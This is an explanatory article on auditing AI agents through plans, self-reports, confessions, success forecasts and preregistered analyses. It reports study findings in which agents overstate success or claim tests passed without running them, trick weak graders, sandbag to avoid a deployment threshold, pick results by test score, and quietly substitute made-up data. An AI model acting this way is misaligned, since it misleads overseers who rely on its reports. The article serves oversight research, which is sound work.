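The agents' final reports mentioned 9.4% of their actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a model that read only the report could reconstruct little of the work, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 1 means it listed the right number of actions of each type. Reports left out about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where a developer later corrected the code.

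The researchers then tested whether reports drift towards the plan:

Drift = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

Steps match if they are of the same type and come in the same order. All four steps in the report about Marlow Pumps match the plan and three match the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports generally didn't resemble the plan more closely than the log. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, the reports tended to describe the abandoned plan better than the actual work.

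Part of this correlation comes from how drift is measured. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so drift can't be positive. The more the log differs from the plan, the higher drift can be. The result is therefore better evidence that some reports match the plan more closely than the log than of how strongly departures from the plan cause this. It also doesn't show that agents mean to mislead, since an agent that summarises its work partly from the plan in its context would produce the same pattern.

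### Counting false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count how many claims in the reports had no support in the log. They had a model judge the claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. Their agreement was 0.185 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's count.

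The hand-checked claims show what a lenient judge can miss. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another said it had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such step.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions by hand and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

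Many of the misleading reports described real work. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. A reader who checked only the health test would have accepted the claim.

With more guidance, a model can do much of this checking. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the log and asked it to find unfaithful claims in a report, it found 60% of them. When they used it to build a detector for the kinds of error they had catalogued, the detector found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A company that uses such a checker should still compare some of its verdicts with a person's, because the earlier judge also had the log and was far too generous.

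### When to hold an agent to its plan

Users complain much more about agents that abandon a plan than about agents that stick to one too rigidly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents failing their users. Of these, 763 (11.5%) described agents that departed from an expected or agreed course of action, and only 35 described agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Another 276 described agents that took consequential steps without asking.

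These counts don't show how common each failure is. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures most of them had experienced were not the ones reported most often on Reddit. Users are also more likely to complain when an agent breaks an agreement than when it follows a mediocre plan, whose flaws they may never notice.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a reason to tolerate departures from a plan in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise it, she argued that plans are resources for action but don't control it, and that people make their actions look planned largely by reconstructing them afterwards. Her critics replied that plans do control action and that deviations are exceptions.

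Some of the bug-fixing results support Suchman. Each model fixed a few bugs only when it worked without a plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan required a test to reproduce the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. The models may have remembered some of these fixes from training, so this isn't clear evidence that they improvised well. Liu and colleagues still advise developers to monitor compliance with plans without trying to maximise it.

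A company can let an agent improvise most steps and still require approval for those that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. That is about one for every five sessions, so asking for approval each time would rarely interrupt anyone. However, the patterns cover only programming commands, and a payment or an email can be just as hard to take back.

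Approval is a useful check only to the extent that people pay attention to what they approve. In Yan's simulated day, people who had written "ask" rules later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Approving a whole plan at the start is an even weaker check if the agent can then depart from the plan. The software should therefore request approval again just before the agent takes an irreversible step, and show whether that step was in the plan.

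For reversible steps, the company could let the agent change its plan as long as it records the change first. If the warehouse is closed, the agent might write that it will look for a signed delivery note instead. The auditor can then judge the reason for the change, knowing the agent wrote it before seeing the note. But a person should approve any relaxation of the rule that two checks must fail, because that would change the standard for accusing a supplier. None of these studies tested such an arrangement.

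### Reports rewarded only for honesty

Agents can often supply facts that their reports leave out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paused agents during 37 coding tasks and asked them about their own work. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A model that could read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly, while the same model with the full record answered 92.7% correctly.

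The reports had often mentioned the relevant event, but in too little detail to answer the question. In one case, an agent found that changing a password could crash a website for some users when they next opened it on another device, but its reports didn't convey when this would happen. An auditor who asks specific questions can recover much of the missing detail, provided the agent answers honestly.

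Training can discourage honesty by rewarding a model for looking successful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to counter this. After the model answers, the developer asks it for a *confession*, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

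In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. These labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. The model admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

A model could try to fool the confession's grader too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest confession will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool the grader 50% of the time, an honest one earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than 50% of the time. The grader probably will, because a model that cheated can easily show how it did so.

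The test used a weak grader that the model could exploit. During training, the model learned to trick the grader with its main answers. The same grader scored its confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

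Most of the misses came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Training helped mainly when the model had misbehaved, by turning vague doubts into clear admissions. On a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, confessions seemed to get worse. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

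Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues could often tell better from the chain of thought whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, though confessions still work when a model writes no chain of thought. The argument that a model benefits from being honest is weakest when the model claims to have done nothing wrong, since checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original work. A more capable model might also be better at judging which lies would succeed.

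Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. The study used only 40 questions per trait and didn't test OpenAI's confession-trained model. Still, an auditor who treats every admission as proof could waste time on problems that don't exist.

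Because OpenAI's method trains the same weights that produce the main answer, it could also change how the model does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by training a small set of extra weights to report honestly. The developer switches these weights off while the model answers.

A confession about Marlow Pumps might reveal that the agent never contacted the warehouse. It probably wouldn't reveal that the agent misspelled the supplier's name as "Marlowe" when searching for an order, because the agent had no reason to think the search had gone wrong. The auditor could find that mistake in the log.

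## Forecasts of success before, during and after a task

A forecast is easier to check than a plan or a self-report because auditors don't need a log of the agent's work. If the agent gives an 85% chance that the auditors will confirm its fraud verdict, they can score the forecast using only that number and their decision. The score is the same whether the agent worked the number out carefully or guessed it.

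### Scoring a forecast

A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent puts its chance of fixing a bug at 72% before it starts and at 92% once it has finished. If the fix fails, the early forecast scores 0.72² = 0.52 and the late one 0.92² = 0.85. If it works, they score 0.08 and 0.01. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

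Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If the true chance of success is p and the forecaster states c, the average score is:

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is smallest when c equals p.

The score mixes calibration with *discrimination*, the ability to rank successes above failures. Two invented forecasters show the difference:

| | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
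|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | Success | 50% | 90% |
| Job 2 | Success | 50% | 90% |
| Job 3 | Failure | 50% | 80% |
| Job 4 | Failure | 50% | 80% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.250 | 0.325 |

A is perfectly calibrated, because half the jobs succeed, but its forecasts don't distinguish the jobs that succeed from those that fail. B ranks every success above every failure, which gives an AUC of 1, but is far too optimistic. Although A has the better score, B may be more useful, because a company that knew B's record could learn to treat a forecast of 80% as a warning. No adjustment would make A's forecasts informative.

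### Hindsight

A forecast has to be recorded before the outcome is known, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, and Fischhoff varied which one, so most of them read a false outcome.

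Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all of them, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, students told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still overestimated what they would have known.

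FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat this work. One, with 890 participants, found the bias, but the two later ones did not.

If the auditors clear Marlow Pumps, the employee who handled the case may remember having had doubts all along. A dated forecast of 85% would contradict that memory, though it might not change what the employee believes. Rubin cites a survey of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Researchers with and without pre-registered studies found their results about equally expected.

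AI judges may have a similar weakness. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging a coding agent's work blamed different steps once they could see what came later.

### One hundred coding tasks

A forecast made after the work is finished can still be a forecast, as long as nobody has tested the work yet. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, examined both early and late forecasts. Before answering, models estimated whether they knew the answer, and afterwards they estimated whether a proposed answer was correct. They did fairly well at both, although their early estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

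Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, put both questions to coding agents. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate agents built on the same models then estimated the chance of success, each with different information:

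- Before the work, the assessor saw the task description and the existing code, which it could read but not run or change.
- During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it saw the task description and the finished patch.
- In a second version of the late review, it saw the same material but had to look for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
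|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination (AUC) before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
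| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Every average in the table is far too high. A forecaster who gave each GPT task a 35% chance of success without reading it would have had a Brier score of 0.23, better than any of GPT's own. That forecaster would need to know the success rate, but a company can estimate it from earlier tasks. Agreement between models was not a sign of accuracy either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

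For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after it, even though the early assessor knew less. None of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% confidence intervals for discrimination were 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after. The three results come from the same 100 tasks, so they are not independent. The intervals extend about 0.12 either way and shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing them to 0.04 either way would take roughly 900 tasks.

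Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. The drop was a poor warning of failure, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. Gemini was a partial exception, since its discrimination between successes and failures rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

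### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the late reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and gave the best Brier score for every model. In one case, a patch added a missing identifier to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer judged the change consistent with the existing code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the identifier from its output, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance.

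Since most patches failed, a reviewer could also improve its score just by lowering every forecast. GPT seems to have done this, as its forecasts fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. A simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary forecasts calibrated them much better than the search for bugs did. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, which suggests that it found real faults, but this difference could also be due to chance. The search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

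Asking a model to explain and fix faults can also make it reject good work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether short programs met their requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell only from 2% to zero. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the request to explain and fix faults must itself have made the difference, as in Sin and colleagues' experiment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26% to 36%.

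### Combining an early and a late forecast

Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the early and late forecasts, which improved calibration compared with the ordinary late review. The average gap between stated chances and actual success rates fell from 42 to 32 points for GPT and from 37 to 31 for Claude. But almost any rule that picks the lower number will help when most tasks fail and nearly all the forecasts are too high.

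The lower of the two forecasts ranked tasks less well than the early forecast alone for both GPT (0.57 against 0.62) and Claude (0.54 against 0.64). The higher forecast ranked them best (0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude) but increased overconfidence. Because several rules were compared on only 100 tasks, the best result may be partly due to luck, so a company should test a rule on new tasks before relying on it.

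### Other models and other tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to forecast their success after every step of 499 coding tasks and again after submitting their work. All the models were overconfident. The final forecast was significantly better than the first at distinguishing successes from failures for only four models.

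The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas the Claude assessor in the later study grew less confident. The instructions may explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked agents about their own chances of success, while Kaddour and colleagues told a separate assessor to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion.

Barkan and colleagues also ran an experiment on short tasks. They had to switch off the models' private reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the whole task before giving its "early" forecast. A company that asks a model for a forecast before a short task has the same problem.

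Results from newer models are more favourable to the late forecast. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled a simulated person doing household tasks. Before a task, they predicted which parts they would complete, and afterwards they judged which they had completed. The later judgements were more accurate for all eight models, though still too optimistic. For five of the eight, confidence also distinguished right judgements from wrong ones better after the task than before it.

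A finished household task is easier to inspect than a patch because an agent can see, for example, whether the lights are on. Even so, one model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten some bread, when the bread was in view on the floor.

A patch can look right and still fail in a situation the reviewer never considers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that had all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. By stricter standards, 55 were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, which was the lowest rate for any model at any setting. Late review therefore missed many errors, but the models made no early forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would catch more.

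More reasoning may not reduce overconfidence. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that additional reasoning had virtually no effect on how far agents overestimated their own results on long, specialised tasks.

### Does a finished patch reassure the reviewer?

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the late reviewer anchors on a plausible patch, much as an auditor can anchor on a verdict. On a task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the early assessor estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The late reviewer found the patch's logic sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

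The averages don't fit this explanation well. If patches generally reassured reviewers, forecasts would rise when a patch appeared. GPT's rose by 3 points, but Claude's fell by 3 and Gemini's by 22. Perhaps a task's difficulty predicts success better than reading a patch without running it does.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by collecting several patches for each task, some right and some wrong, and rewriting half of them to look more polished without changing what they do. If appearance reassures reviewers, they should give the polished versions higher forecasts. Task difficulty couldn't explain that difference, because it would be the same for both versions. Some reviewers could also record a forecast before opening the patch, to test whether doing so makes them less swayed by its appearance.

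### Where scoring breaks down

One forecast says little about whether an agent is well calibrated, and even 20 may be too few. Suppose the invoice agent says 85% every time but is right only 70% of the time. Over 20 verdicts, it has an 11% chance of being right at least 17 times, which would match or exceed its forecast. Over 100 verdicts, its chance of being right at least 85 times is below one in a thousand.

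Results can also vary between attempts at the same task. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts at long coding tasks, but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. The same forecast could therefore look accurate on one attempt at a task and inaccurate on another.

An agent that does the task itself can make its forecast come true. It could get a perfect Brier score by forecasting a 0% chance of success and then failing on purpose. Anyone who rewards accurate forecasts should also reward success, or have a separate agent make the forecasts, as Kaddour and colleagues did. The auditor can also influence the result if she sees the 85% before deciding whether to confirm the verdict.

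Often it isn't clear what counts as success. For 32 of the 55 patches that Shen and colleagues counted as wrong, the error was in behaviour that the original request may not have required. Passing a test may not show success either. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, chose tasks where developers had later discovered a further defect. Eleven models both solved the task and avoided that defect only 6% to 25% of the time.

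Data analysis has no simple pass or fail, but researchers can still score forecasts about it. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed a finished analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different versions would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and what other runs had found was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was no effect.

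### Whether to delegate and whether to accept

An early forecast can help a company decide whether to give an agent the task at all. Delegating is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds:

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure)

If a success earns as much as a failure costs, the threshold for accepting a task is 50%. If a failure costs three times what a success earns, it is 75%. Overconfidence can therefore lead a model to accept jobs on which it should expect to lose money. Barkan and colleagues offered models coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions mostly made sense given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, started turning down about half the jobs and began to make a profit,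 while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

Training can make early forecasts more useful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for forecasts with good Brier scores as well as for success. The model learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Telling attempts apart matters more for a late forecast, because the company uses it to decide whether to accept an attempt, send the work to a person or have the agent try again.

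A company with access to a model's activations might predict the model's success better from them than by asking it for a forecast. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted the success of three small models more accurately from the models' activations than from the text the models wrote.

For the invoices, the company could record one forecast before the investigation and have a separate agent make another after looking for errors in the finished case. The second agent shouldn't see the first forecast, which might anchor it. Once the company has a few hundred audited cases, it can work out how often the verdicts at each forecast level were right and adjust new forecasts to match. If verdicts with a forecast of 85% are right only half the time, it should treat 85% as 50% when deciding whether a person needs to check a case.

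## Binding an AI analyst to a plan before it sees the data

Forecasts help the company decide how much to trust each verdict, but it needs a study to learn whether the invoice system reduces losses from fraud. Suppose it randomly assigns half its suppliers to the system and the rest to human clerks for six months, then asks an AI agent to analyse the results.

The agent has to decide how to measure losses, which suppliers to exclude, which months to compare and what to adjust for. With four options for each, there are 256 possible analyses. A human analyst would quickly tire of running them, but an agent could run them all in an afternoon and report the one with the smallest p-value. Its report could look just like one based on a single planned test.

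Many researchers already delegate such work to AI. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

### Many AI analysts, different conclusions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 complete analyses without human help. Despite the title, they used three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI tools make programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

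The agents ran on four models, and each received one of five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it not to mention the search in its report. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, then audited every transcript and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

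Agents with the same data and question often disagreed about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. On the television question, even the analyses that passed the audit differed in the direction of the effect they found. The share of "supported" verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% with the neutral one. Excluding those runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it.

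Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, give a smaller example. They told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey, and another to find none. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855. The results conflict less than these p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for each extra 10 units of vitamin D, and the second agent's confidence interval, from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, includes that figure. But someone who read only one of the reports would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

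### What agents choose without orders to cheat

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, favour good results when nobody tells them to. Both systems plan, run and write up machine-learning experiments. Researchers in this field normally train a program on one set of data, compare versions of it on a second, and use a third, the *test set*, only for the final score.

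Each system chose the best of five finished experiments. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, so the experiment that did best on the first two sets appeared to do worst on the third. They had each system choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times.

| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on the first two sets | 78.5% | 43.5% |
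| Agent Laboratory: worst on the first two sets | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on the first two sets | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on the first two sets | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were therefore choosing partly by test score, which inflates the score they report. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or picked whichever measure of success looked better. However, both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with made-up data, and didn't mention it in their papers.

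Newer models also select favourable results when a request allows it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the agent with the highest rate 98%. A single planned test would produce one 5% of the time. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

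An agent's claim to be limiting its search is also weak evidence that it did so. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On a different dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

Agents do less harm when they have fewer choices. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, had eleven models analyse randomised experiments in which the treatment did nothing. Over ten rounds, the agents could change only which past facts the analysis adjusted for, such as a customer's earlier reviews, and they saw the result each time. They reported a false effect in 11.1% of the experiments. The first analysis they proposed, before seeing any results, gave a false effect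 in 7.5%. When software locked each analysis before releasing the results it would apply to, the rate was 6.8%. Locking therefore removed the harm done by searching, though both lower rates were still above the ideal 5%.

### A procedure for the company

The company could bind its agent to a plan as follows.

1. **Withhold the outcomes.** The auditor gives the agent the list of suppliers and their histories but keeps the figures for losses. She can supply made-up losses so that the agent can test its code.
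2. **Record the plan.** The agent writes down the hypothesis, the analysis (preferably as finished code) and a decision rule. The rule might be that the system counts as a success if average losses are at least 10% lower than with the clerks and the p-value is below 0.05.
3. **Seal the record.** The auditor stores a dated copy that the agent can't edit.
4. **Release the data.** Only now does the agent receive the real losses.
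5. **Run the plan.** The agent runs the sealed code unchanged and reports the result, whatever it is.
6. **Label every departure.** If the agent finds that someone entered one loss twice, it can add a corrected analysis, marked as unplanned and with the reason.
7. **Keep the full log.** The log should cover every file the agent opens and every analysis it runs.

A plan needs to specify the decision rule, which turns estimates into a verdict, as carefully as the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When a prompt told Claude Code to look for results that favored the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. It did this mostly by leaving out the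 decision rule. If a company sealed only the code, the AI could still run the analysis faithfully and report a conclusion that the estimates don't support.

An agent may also run more analyses than it planned. Claude Code's designs implied about 20 analyses per run, but it delivered 53 on average. Codex delivered roughly as many as it had planned. Human teams working on the same question also exceeded their plans, by a factor of 1.8. Extra analyses are harmless as long as the agent labels them and keeps the planned result at the top of the report.

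Withholding data from an agent works only if it hasn't already seen them. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings about the referees from their training data and didn't analyse the dataset at all. An agent is less likely to have seen data on the company's own losses than a famous public dataset.

### Sealing a plan without showing it

The company may want to commit to its plan while keeping it secret. If the clerks learned that the study would count only payments above a certain size, they might check those payments more carefully than usual.

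A *cryptographic hash* makes this possible. It turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that gives the same string.

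The company would hash its plan and send only the hash to the auditor before she releases the losses. After the study, the company would show her the plan, and she would hash it herself. If her hash matches the one she received, the company has not changed the plan.

A short plan is easy to guess, however. Suppose a clerk sees the hash and knows that the plan is "Count payments above €X", where X is a multiple of 1,000 up to 100,000. He could hash all 100 versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the plan before hashing it and reveals the string only at the end. The clerk would then have to guess the string too, which is infeasible if it is long enough.

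A matching hash proves that the text existed when the auditor received the hash, and that nobody has altered it since. The hash contains no date, so the auditor relies on her own record of when she received it. The match doesn't show whether the agent had already seen the losses, whether it later followed the plan, or how many plans the company hashed. The company could hash 20 plans, each with a different measure of success, and reveal only the one that worked. The auditor can prevent this by accepting only one hash per study, and she can check the log for earlier access to the losses.

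Public registries have the same weakness. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points to two partial remedies. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public.

### Registering experiments on AI models

When a model is the subject of an experiment or produces its data, researchers have to choose the model, the prompt and many settings, and each choice can change the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary p-hacking because the researcher shapes the data as well as choosing how to analyse them.

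*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates show anchoring, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. On her scale, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have chosen a defensible set-up and reported anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

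Her registration template asks for:

- the exact version of the model, its settings and the full text of every prompt
- rules for repeating failed requests and for handling refusals or unreadable answers
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule
- every model and prompt the researcher will use to check that the result is robust, with a promise to report them all
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried

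The last item matters because a researcher could try 15 prompts, find one that works, and register only that one. Vaccaro admits that a dishonest researcher can still lie about the earlier attempts.

### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Data from a model are hard to withhold because anyone with access to the model can generate them in minutes. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers then can't tune their prompts to the test model before registering, because it hasn't been released.

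They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of peer reviews from 2020 a model would label as AI-written. The true share should be zero, because the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was on which of two consecutive days a person ate fewer calories, according to their food diary. The second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

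| | Hacks that worked on one model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Most of these figures come from models that were already available. The researchers also registered the experiment on 25 March 2026 and ran it on the next qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

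The food result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 100 pairs of diaries. A model choosing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. A "hack" that worked by luck would therefore fail on the next model 69% of the time, close to the 73% the researchers found. Still, a method that prevents people from reporting lucky results is useful whether or not anyone was tuning the prompts.

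A researcher might try to get around the rule by registering the combination that had worked best so far. At least 60% of hacks chosen this way still failed. Within one company's models, at least 50% failed, though the samples were small. When Thomas and colleagues built a real difference into the food data, testing the next model detected it about as often as retesting the same model.

The main drawback is the wait for a qualifying model, which had a median of about ten days and an average of 14.5 for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. The researcher also has to accept whichever model comes next, unless it fails a standard set in advance. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection, because four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations.

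### Room for exploration

A strict plan could stop an agent from noticing something nobody expected. Suppose the invoice system works well for foreign suppliers and badly for domestic ones. The agent should report this as an unplanned finding, and the company can test it on the next six months of invoices.

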